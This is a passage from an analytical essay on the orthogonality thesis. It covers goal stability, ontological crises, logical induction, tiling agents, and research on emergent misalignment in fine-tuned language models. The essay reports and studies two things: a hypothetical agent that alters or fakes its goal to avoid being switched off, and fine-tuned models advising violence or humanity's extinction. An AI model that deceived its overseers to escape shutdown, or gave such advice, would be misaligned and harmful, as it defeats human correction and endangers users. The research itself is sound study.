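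Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent Go program could consider all of these thoughts without agreeing with them. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is false that keeping a promise is better, other things being equal, and greater intelligence makes the program less likely to believe falsehoods. If "better" means something like "leads to less suffering", the program can agree that keeping a promise is better and still not care. The program could also consider replacing its goal, but it would use its present goal to decide, so it would usually keep that goal.

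The example of the general supports Häggström's view more than Müller and Cannon's. She gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, so she has widened her frame without questioning her final goal. She could also ask whether the war was worth winning, but the answer would make a difference only if she cared about something besides victory. Most people care about many things, which may be why reflection changes their goals as often as it does.

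Häggström concedes that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. The reply would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who knew them had to act on them. He is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but doesn't rule it out. He adds that even if it held, it might not save humanity. If the moral truth were that pleasure should be maximized, a machine that acted on it might replace people with matter arranged to produce pleasure more efficiently.

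Armstrong pointed out to Häggström that there are possibilities between orthogonality and the Tall Order. A machine that keeps revising its goal may eventually settle on one it no longer revises. This could be almost any goal if orthogonality is true, but only one under the Tall Order. If there were, say, a dozen, designers would have to find out which were good and start the machine with a goal that would lead to one of those. The way machines reason about their goals would then limit which goals they could end up with, but the designers' choice would still matter.

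### Understanding morality without being moved by it

Dung thinks the objection about reflection overlooks the difference between being able to work out what is right and wanting to do it. Even if a superintelligence had to be excellent at moral reasoning, the orthogonality thesis could still be true. The superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and always know what it ought to do, without wanting to do it. A machine that wanted only paperclips could use its understanding of morality to predict what people would object to.

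Dung's distinction is also relevant to the last part of Häggström's Tall Order. Moral internalism is the view that moral judgments motivate the people who make them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Together, these fairly popular views can seem to imply that a superintelligence would be moral.

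Dung argues that it doesn't, even if the strongest version of internalism is true. Internalists usually accept that there could be a professor who knows everything about moral philosophy and gives excellent advice but feels no inclination to follow it herself. They say only that she isn't sincerely making a moral judgment when she says "I ought to keep my promise". Similarly, if a machine announced that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, internalism would imply that the announcement wasn't a genuine moral judgment, which Dung says is "not comforting".

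People seem to revise their final goals, so a defender of orthogonality has to explain why machines might not. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise, or that people and machines may differ in this respect. The first explanation doesn't fit Scrooge well, because his basic drives were the same before and after his change of heart. The second seems more promising, but it depends on how the machine works.

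Dung says that undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested something close to this, namely that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may be so closely connected that removing one would damage the other. Reinforcement learning provides some evidence against such a connection, because developers can train a system to do well by almost any reward. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks from an equally wide range of rewards.

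## What happens to a goal when the agent changes its world-model or itself

A machine may not keep the goal it starts with. As it learns more, it may stop believing that the things its goal refers to exist. If it can rewrite its own code, it may choose to change the goal. If it has competitors, machines with other goals may replace it. So even if a machine can start with almost any goal, its intelligence might still affect which goal it ends up with.

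### When the world turns out to contain different things

An agent may discover that its ontology, or view of what exists, is wrong. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, leaving its utility function with nothing to measure.

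The temperature goal was exact in the old model and became unclear only because the agent learned more, so this problem is different from the vagueness of the word "paperclip". AIXI avoids the problem because its goal refers only to its inputs, and the set of possible inputs never changes. De Blanc rejects that solution because programmers care about the world, not about a signal the agent could tamper with.

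He proposes translating each state in the new model into states in the old one, then applying the old utility function:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{t} \phi(t \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(t)$$

Here $\phi(t \mid s)$ is how strongly the new state $s$ corresponds to the old state $t$. In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares. His program searched for the translation that made the two models match as closely as possible on what the agent would see and where each move would take it. The table shows the best result from ten runs and its effect on the agent's goal and on a different goal, standing in the second square from the left.

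| New square | Old square | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation works well when the goal is the right end, but when the goal is the second square, it gives the agent half credit for standing in the middle, which the original goal didn't include. Even the first result depends on how the goal is interpreted. In the old model, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same square, so the old utility function didn't determine which of them mattered. De Blanc admits that standing one step short of the right end would be just about plausible as the new goal. He also calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

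Taylor uses ontological crises to argue against strong orthogonality. More intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, and the natural way to state a goal is in terms of an ontology, so intelligence and goals should be correlated. If a new theory only added detail to the old one, an agent could translate its goal perfectly. But relativity contradicts Newtonian physics in places, so a translation between them must distort something. An agent could choose the translation with the least distortion, as de Blanc's program tries to do, but Taylor thinks the choice of how to measure distortion is more like a preference than a requirement of rationality.

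Suppose the disease program has to minimise cases of "the fever", and its first model divides people into those who have it and those who don't. It then learns that a microbe causes the fever, that some infected people aren't hot, and that some people are hot for unrelated reasons. In one town, 10 people are both hot and infected, 20 are infected but not hot, and 5 are hot but not infected. The program can use only one of two treatments.

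| Treatment | People still hot | People still infected |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling drug | 0 | 30 |
| Antibiotic | 5 | 0 |

The program should choose the cooling drug if "has the fever" now means "is hot", and the antibiotic if it means "is infected". Both meanings fit the cases the old model was built to describe, and further research on the microbe won't show which one to use.

A defender of orthogonality can reply that the program has only re-expressed its goal. De Blanc suggests that programmers could state a utility function for one ontology and use a rule to translate it into all the others before they switch the agent on. The agent would then have a complete goal from the start and would learn only which part of it applied. This reply works if such a rule exists. Otherwise, the agent's final goal is incomplete, and how it gets completed may depend on how the agent happens to think.

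Either way, ontological crises don't push different agents toward the same goal. If the paperclip and disease programs both learned quantum physics, they would translate different goals and end up with different results. Some goals might not survive at all. A commenter on Arbital's entry asked whether a powerful agent could try to maximise phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought things gave off when they burned. Yudkowsky replied that the answer was the same as for paperclips. But an agent that learned there was no phlogiston might decide to burn as much as possible, or conclude that it had nothing to do.

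### Beliefs that change through thought alone

The disease program changed its ontology because of new evidence, but an agent can also change its beliefs just by thinking. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi shouldn't be sure what it is, but can find out without an experiment. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. If the digit is 7, that follows from arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

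*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner whose beliefs are prices in a market. Every mathematical claim has a share that pays one dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 10 cents means the reasoner gives the claim a probability of 10 percent. Programs called traders buy and sell shares while a slow theorem prover settles claims. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

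Suppose the reasoner prices each claim of the form "the nth digit of pi is 7" at 30 cents, where n is enormous. A trader that sells one share in each claim receives 30 cents a share and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, so it makes an average profit of 20 cents a share. To stop losing money, the reasoner has to lower its price to about 10 cents, and it can learn to do this long before the theorem prover reaches those digits.

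Traders can also exploit inconsistent prices. For any digit, exactly one of the ten claims "it is 0", "it is 1" and so on is true. If the ten shares cost $1.20 in total, a trader can sell one of each, pay out one dollar on the true claim and keep 20 cents. So the prices must eventually add up to one dollar, even while nobody knows the digit.

The main theorem of *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) is that, for any theorem prover, some computable sequence of beliefs meets the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces one, but it is far too slow to be practical. It also can't choose which questions to think about, and its guarantees mostly concern what happens eventually.

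Taylor uses logical induction to argue against both strong orthogonality and the opposite view, which she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent and usable set of axioms for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some claims. The theorem prover never settles these claims, so two logical inductors can assign them different probabilities forever, which means that more thought doesn't have to lead to full agreement.

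But reasoning does affect the prices of these claims. Taylor imagines adding symbols for value to the market's language. Suppose the disease program prices "a mild fever counts as harm" at 60 cents and "a severe headache counts as harm" at 40 cents, and one of its axioms implies that if the fever counts, so does the headache. A trader can sell the first share and buy the second, which brings in 20 cents. If the fever counts, the headache does too, and the two payments cancel out. If the fever doesn't count, the trader owes nothing and gains a dollar if the headache counts. To stop this, the program has to raise the price of the second claim or lower the price of the first. Both might end up at 40 cents, or both at 60, so reasoning changes the program's values without determining what they should be.

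Taylor generalises from this to the obliqueness thesis, that strong orthogonality and diagonality are both false. In her view, agents have parts that change with intelligence but don't converge completely, so they don't usually divide into values that are independent of intelligence and beliefs that converge as it increases. The duality between belief and utility strengthens her argument, since an observer could describe some of an agent's unsettled beliefs as values. She guesses that the truth is only about 3 degrees from full convergence, though she says it is unclear what that number would measure.

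The example worked because the program treated what counts as harm as an open question. If its code instead counts people with a temperature above 38 degrees, the market will have prices for claims about how many such people a plan would leave, but reasoning about those claims can't change what the code counts. A defender of strong orthogonality could add that any open mathematical question within a goal is part of that goal's difficulty, which the strong form allows for. Taylor accepts that something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible. Her thesis is more convincing as a description of people, and perhaps of trained networks, than as a limit on what someone could build.

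### Why an agent would protect its goal

Häggström's reply about the Go program relied on the idea that an agent would use its current goal to decide whether to replace that goal. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want anyone to be murdered and would expect to commit murders after taking it. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer would expect to make fewer paperclips if it started caring about people instead, so it would keep its goal. A goal is reflectively stable if an agent that has it would keep it when free to rewrite itself.

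According to Arbital, this argument doesn't imply that false beliefs are as stable as goals, because an agent has a good reason to let its beliefs depend on evidence. An agent that believes the sky is green would expect a version of itself that believed the sky was blue to be wrong. But if it thinks the sky is probably green but might be blue, it can expect to do better by looking up and believing what it sees. A paperclip maximizer has no similar reason to let camera images determine whether it wants paperclips, because that wouldn't lead to more of them.

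The argument shows that an agent would want to keep its goal, but not that it could do so while becoming arbitrarily intelligent. The commenter who asked about phlogiston also gave the example of circular preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up poorer with the same drink. An agent might want to keep such preferences even though they would limit how powerful it could become. Yudkowsky answered that the important arguments still work for agents without circular preferences. That seems right for a goal like making paperclips, but he concedes that intelligence can rule out some sets of preferences. The commenter suspected there are other restrictions nobody has found.

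### Approving a successor

Gandhi knows what the pill does, but an agent that rewrites itself to become smarter may not know what its new version will do, because the new version will think of plans that the old one couldn't. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies "tiling" agents, which approve building successors very like themselves, with similar goals. The most straightforward design for such an agent runs into a problem in mathematical logic.

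Suppose the paperclip program takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action will serve its goal. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves in T is true. For each claim φ, such as "pressing the green button will produce more paperclips", the program has to prove in T:

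$$\mathrm{Provable}_T(\varphi) \rightarrow \varphi$$

This looks harmless, since the program already relies on proofs in T. But Löb's theorem says that T can prove this sentence only if T can prove φ itself. To see why, suppose T proves the guarantee for φ, and consider a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then φ". (Gödel showed how to write sentences that refer to themselves in this way.)

1. Suppose T proves L. T can check that proof, so it also proves "T proves L". Putting this together with L, it proves φ.
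2. By the guarantee, if T proves φ, then φ is true. So if T proves L, φ is true.
3. That is exactly what L says, so this argument has proved L. T can carry out every step of the argument, so T proves L.
4. By the first step, T therefore proves φ.

A system that gave the guarantee for every claim would prove every claim, including "pressing the green button destroys all paperclips". The program can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system if T can show that the weaker system is reliable. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, and an agent that rewrote itself many times would gradually lose the ability to prove useful things.

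The Löbian obstacle is the same whatever the goal, because the proof works for any φ. The disease program would face it with "closing the well will prevent fever", and a program designed to do what is best for everyone would face it too. The obstacle is therefore a reason to doubt that a proof-based agent can safely improve itself, but not to expect its goal to move in any particular direction.

The obstacle also depends on how the agent reasons. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch some of the first tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. One concerns an agent that chooses in advance what to do in every situation. If the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because it could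 get the same result by choosing to behave as the rewritten version would.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since no real agent can plan every decision at once. An agent that makes its decisions separately can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, the agent chooses a red or a green button twice, without remembering its first choice the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it chooses red the other time, red is worth $4 and green only $2, so it chooses red. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself. To prove their theorem for this kind of agent, they have to assume that it faces no problems like this one, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

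These theorems do not restrict the utility function, and neither did the earlier work on tiling. According to an Arbital entry, by early 2017 that work had produced designs for agents that could examine themselves and keep their goals, but needed astronomical amounts of computing time. The entry argues that anyone who thinks all AIs will come to value human life must believe that engineers can make these designs efficient for agents with that goal but not for agents that want to make paperclips. Nobody has given a good reason to believe this, though the designs are so far from practical that they are only weak evidence about agents people might build.

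### Changing a goal to gain trust

The first tiling theorem assumes that outcomes depend only on what an agent does. But others may treat an agent differently because of what they think it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* argues that this can give an agent a reason to change its final goal.

Suppose the paperclip program would make a million paperclips if people left it running, but there is a 90 percent chance that they will discover its goal and switch it off first. Its expected output is 100,000 paperclips. If it visibly rewrites itself to give equal weight to paperclips and people's wishes, the chance that they switch it off falls to 20 percent, and it will make 400,000 paperclips if they don't. Its expected output is then 320,000, so rewriting itself serves its original goal better. Gandhi might likewise take the pill if someone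 would otherwise kill a thousand people.

A promise wouldn't be enough, because the program would have no reason to keep it once people could no longer switch it off. The paper describes a similar problem in which Alice can be nice or mean to an AI. The AI would like to promise her a reward for being nice, but she knows it would gain nothing by rewarding her afterwards. If it could make itself strongly dislike breaking promises, and show her that it had, she would be nice. It might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that nobody would bother to blackmail it.

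This works only if the agent cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly see its goal. If it can convincingly fake a change of goal, it doesn't need to make one. A good reputation can sometimes serve the same purpose. But the paper notes that reputation matters less for an agent that can rewrite itself, because it can cheat someone and then make itself trustworthy to everyone else.

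The paper describes three environments. In the first, one agent is far more powerful than everyone else and doesn't need their trust, so the orthogonality thesis holds in full. In the second, an agent has a few strong neighbours and would probably change part of its goal. In the third, many equally powerful agents compete so fiercely that a small disadvantage could eliminate any of them. Each would gradually give up more of its original goal until they all had nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing the others.

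According to the paper, its cases refute the claim that orthogonality holds in every environment, but not the claim that it holds in at least one, which is much closer to Bostrom's thesis. The cases also don't clearly refute Yudkowsky's strong form, which is about whether pursuing a goal requires extra complication. But the program became less devoted to paperclips because it was good at working out how to get more of them, so anyone predicting what a machine will pursue in a world full of other agents can't safely assume that it will keep its original goal.

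### Whether competition favours certain goals

Competition could also change which goals are common without any agent changing its own. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't make machines kind. It argues that such a maximizer is unlikely to win in the long run. It would have to keep its idea of a paperclip intact through repeated ontological crises, keep caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and turn down rewrites that would make its motives more useful for survival. All this takes effort, which a rival that valued intelligence for its own sake could spend on becoming more capable. The essay takes this idea from the philosopher Nick Land, who thought that drives such as self-preservation and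 gaining resources aren't just means to other ends.

The essay accepts the usual reply that a paperclip maximizer can do science and gather resources as a means to making paperclips, but doubts that it would do as well as a rival over a long competition. Even a small handicap could matter. If the two start with equal resources, and the maximizer's grow by 9.5 percent a year while its rival's grow by 10 percent, the maximizer will have about 39 percent of the total after a century and about 1 percent after a thousand years.

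But the essay doesn't show that the handicap would be a constant share of the maximizer's resources. The maximizer could wait until it had won before making any paperclips, and until then it would only have to remember what a paperclip is and sometimes translate the idea into a new world-model. The share of its resources this took would become negligible as it grew. If the competition never ended, though, the maximizer would never make any paperclips, and an observer might not be able to tell it from its rival.

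There is better evidence that keeping a goal separate from the rest of the agent makes the agent less efficient. The essay *orthogonality is expensive* points out that such an agent has to search for a good plan each time, whereas a trained network can learn good responses in advance and produce them quickly. The network can also ignore anything that doesn't affect its reward. Competition might therefore favour agents whose goals are built into their habits, like the Q-learning agent that couldn't immediately adjust to a heavier umbrella. But the inefficiency comes from making the goal easy to replace. An agent could have efficient habits for making paperclips or for preventing disease, so this doesn't show that competition would favour either goal.

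Critics of the selection essay replied that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could design, and that competition obviously favours some goals over others. They are right about Bostrom's thesis, and the essay largely concedes the point. Its argument still matters to forecasters, for whom a tendency towards certain goals would be enough. The essay doesn't need the claim that every superintelligence people design would have one of a few goals. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* reports that Armstrong himself noted that contradicting orthogonality doesn't require a claim this strong.

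A more damaging criticism is that "more intelligence" isn't a single goal. Two agents could both value it and spend their resources on different branches of mathematics. Competition also doesn't always favor intelligence. One commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* pointed to the enormous success of ants and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could easily change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

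The essay also relies on the controversial idea that the same drives are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of this idea establishes a version strong enough to show that AI systems would seek power and disempower humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that the idea has some truth but probably doesn't predict much, because we can't always say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what it wants. For example, a steel mill may be worth more than a hospital to the paperclip program but less to the disease program. The paper suggests that the idea predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

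Such an agent is also the biggest problem for the selection argument. If a paperclip maximizer got far enough ahead to stop everyone else from competing, it would no longer face selection by rivals. The essay admits that this is the strongest objection, but replies that keeping control forever would be extremely difficult and require great intelligence. That is plausible, but the maximizer could use its intelligence to stay in control without coming to value intelligence for its own sake.

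Christiano has suggested more specific reasons why only some goals might be stable in powerful systems. In his comments on Arbital's entry, he imagines an agent made of many internal processes, some of which are good at spreading through the agent whether or not they serve its goal. An agent with the goal of making paperclips would have to keep suppressing the processes that didn't serve it. An agent whose only goal was to expand might be able to let them spread and avoid that effort. He also suggests that the most useful learning methods might work best for goals about sensory data, so an agent with any other kind of goal would always have to use a fraction of its resources to direct those methods towards it.

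He also suggests that an agent can't make all its smaller decisions independently of its goal, so it has to keep information about the goal throughout the system. A complicated goal would then take more resources to keep than a simple one. The agent could instead store a short reference, such as "whatever is written in that envelope", but even this might be longer than the simplest goals. This is one reason to worry more about whether an agent will keep human values than whether it will keep a goal like making paperclips. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* adds that any agent is smaller than its world and has to compress its picture of it, so some concepts will be too large for the agent to hold.

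Christiano thought these were possible but did not mainly expect them, and he thought a small loss of efficiency would be regrettable but far from catastrophic. In his simple model, two projects race to take over the world and the more productive one wins. Luck typically changes each project's productivity by a factor of two in either direction, so a project with a 5 percent handicap still has about a 48 percent chance of winning. He added that the handicap would matter more in a longer competition, such as one lasting a thousand years, because luck would average out.

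## Language models, which learn reasoning and values from the same training

Christiano asks whether agents that already have a goal can keep it without putting themselves at too great a disadvantage. Language models get whatever goals they have from the same training that teaches them to reason. If a system's way of reasoning is ever hard to separate from its goals, it should be hard to separate in language models.

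### One set of parameters for abilities and values

Developers train a language model in stages, and every stage adjusts the same parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text, and training adjusts the parameters to make the correct word more probable. This gives the model most of its knowledge and much of its reasoning ability. It also teaches the model about values, because predicting what a nurse, a judge and a swindler will write requires some grasp of what each cares about. On the simulator account, the model can then imitate all three without sharing any of their aims.

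Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples, such as questions with helpful answers. It usually adds little knowledge but makes one kind of answer much more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training on scores from people's ratings mostly affects the model's manner and values, while training on scores from checking solutions to mathematical problems mostly affects its ability.

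But training meant to improve a model's abilities can also change its values. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that fine-tuning models on mathematics, logic and common-sense reasoning exercises generally made them more likely to go along with harmful requests. The effect varied by model, though, and one small model, OLMo2-1B, did slightly better on one of the safety tests after training on chains of logical deductions.

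Unlike AIXI, whose formula contains its reward, a finished language model contains no copy of the scores its developers used to train it. The developers used those scores to change the model's parameters and stopped calculating them when training ended. Nobody can open the model and replace "be helpful" with "make paperclips", as a programmer could in the paperclip and disease programs. To give the model a different goal, someone has to train it further or write the goal into the prompt.

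### The argument that orthogonality fails for language models

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. It notes that with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 500-word answer could take $10^{2000}$ forms, too many for any computer to score against a goal. A language model instead goes straight to plausible next words. What counts as plausible depends on how people write, and people mostly write things that their readers will accept as both true and decent. After "Killing innocent people is", the word "wrong" is likely and "OK" is not. Learning to choose plausible words therefore makes the model's answers both correct and acceptable, so the model doesn't store knowledge and values separately.

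The paper applies this to Bostrom's paperclip example. If someone asked a language model to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, it would consider machinery, steel and perhaps new materials. Even if the model found a way to turn living tissue into paperclips, the paper argues, the probability of its suggesting human bodies as raw material would be zero, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

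This is a good argument against a planner that lists and scores every possible plan, but a capable paperclip maximizer wouldn't work like that. Go programs also face far more possible games than they could examine, and they learn from experience which moves are worth considering, without learning any human ethics. A machine could presumably learn in the same way which steps tend to lead to more paperclips. It would only need a sense of what is relevant to making paperclips.

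The plausibility of a continuation also depends on the text before it. In a fictional murderer's confession, "Killing innocent people is" might well continue with "easy". A model that has learned that people condemn murder has also learned how murderers talk in novels. If further training made that kind of answer more plausible in ordinary conversation, the same selection of plausible continuations would produce a harmful assistant. This leaves open whether the model would still know as much as before.

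### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people then asked the model about other subjects, it told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues didn't see it when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned from what the code implied about its author as well as from the code itself.

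*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers. They tested every copy on 44 prompts designed to bring out misaligned behaviour. The copies trained on correct answers stayed aligned, but those trained on incorrect answers in any of the eight areas became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

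Wang and colleagues got the same effect from reinforcement learning by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example. They therefore take the result as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

The effect also occurs outside OpenAI's models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four freely downloadable models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times. Between 17 and 35 percent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on good advice in the same areas gave at most one misaligned answer in 240.

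### What happened to the models' abilities

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to compare two ways of making a model misaligned. Models fine-tuned on answers in the voice of a malicious character scored almost the same as before. Models fine-tuned on incorrect advice did worse across the exam. It seems that a model can become malicious and keep its knowledge, but that training it on incorrect advice also somewhat damages that knowledge.

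Domingues and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with eight models and thirteen sets of training data. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and used only questions outside the subject of the training. For each behaviour, they calculated how much of the remaining room for getting worse the model had used up:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

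Here $r$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If a model deceived people in 20 percent of its answers before the training and 60 percent afterwards, $\Delta$ would be 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Each ability score is the average of three tests, on science questions, school mathematics and following instructions.

| Model | Average $\Delta$ | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
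|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models' abilities changed by no more than two points, yet four of those six still behaved considerably worse. But these models also rambled or missed the point more often. Domingues and colleagues left incoherent answers out of the behaviour scores, so the scores describe only part of what the models wrote. Ministral had the largest shift in behaviour and the largest loss of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Training on insecure code also affected these models much less than it affected GPT-4o. They gave almost no misaligned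 answers to Betley's eight main questions afterwards, although they did discriminate more.

Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its architecture could be the reason, because the fine-tuning method didn't alter the part that passes information between words in 48 of the model's 64 layers. If so, a model's architecture can affect how easily a given kind of training changes its values, but this doesn't show that architecture determines what those values are.

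These experiments are evidence against the conclusion of *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. The misaligned models could still do school mathematics, and they used information from their training to give plainly unethical advice. Bostrom's thesis requires only that such combinations of ability and values be possible, and researchers can now produce them by training ordinary assistants on a few thousand examples. Wang and colleagues also found that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

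This evidence supports the paper's premise better than its conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o only to give wrong answers about cars, but it also began to recommend crimes such as bank robbery. In these networks, making answers less correct also made them less acceptable, as one would expect if a shared process selects for both. In the paperclip program, by contrast, a programmer could edit the line that scores plans without changing anything else about the program.

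A language model's values can change a great deal while its abilities stay roughly the same, but developers can't necessarily change one value without changing others. The experiments moved models towards a kind of villain common in human writing, so they don't show that fine-tuning could make a brilliant model care only about counting the sand on Boracay. Even if attempts to give a language model that goal failed, an AI system with a different design might still be able to have it.

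### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which have a recognisable meaning. They compared GPT-4o before and after the harmful training and tested the features that had become more active. The most important one responded to toxic characters in text. Adding it to the original model's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models removed most of the misalignment. Vetter and colleagues found a similar feature in Gemma 3 27B. Turning it up made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent from fine-tuning.

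*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that these representations of character exist in the model before the harmful training. On this view, the model learns many characters in pre-training, and fine-tuning makes it more likely to respond as one of them. This fits the simulator account, although whether the model shares the character's goals may not matter to a user who follows harmful advice.

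Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Apparently, the models had to be trained to answer as a villain would.

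Some researchers don't accept the explanation in terms of characters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that they could use the original model's internal representation to predict which prompts would get the worst answers. Prompts closer to the training data in that representation tended to get worse answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment across twelve combinations of models and data. They found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one misaligned model to another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could also partly predict a model's answers after fine-tuning from its activity beforehand.

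If Li and colleagues are right, harmful training changes, to varying degrees, what a model does in situations that resemble the training, and the model may have no single set of values for the training to replace. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misalignment on Betley's questions, and their results give this some support. In 68 percent of the pairs, the two models' $\Delta$ for at least one kind of behaviour differed by more than 0.2.

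### Moral judgments that affect grammar and prices

Values and knowledge can also get mixed up without any harmful fine-tuning. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very bad to very good, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical mistakes. People's moral and grammatical ratings of the sentences were almost uncorrelated, at 0.05 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.8 to a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop.

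In another set of sentences, the researchers mentioned an object in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist during a kidney donation, and asked the models what it was worth. Qwen2.5 7B's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with how moral the action was and only 0.24 with the real prices. Price and grammar had little effect on the moral ratings. When the researchers reversed the part of the models' internal activity that represented moral value, the models judged grammar and prices more accurately.

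*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* would predict this mixture of knowledge and values, but it also holds that values help a model find what is relevant, whereas here they made the models worse at estimating the price of a watch. The mixture isn't inevitable, since the models that developers offer only through their own services kept morality and grammar apart, although some of them, including GPT-5.4 nano, still confused morality with price. Cho and colleagues found no link between the mixture and a model's size. Models from the same family tended to be alike, which suggests that the details of training matter more than size.

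### Whether models have consistent preferences

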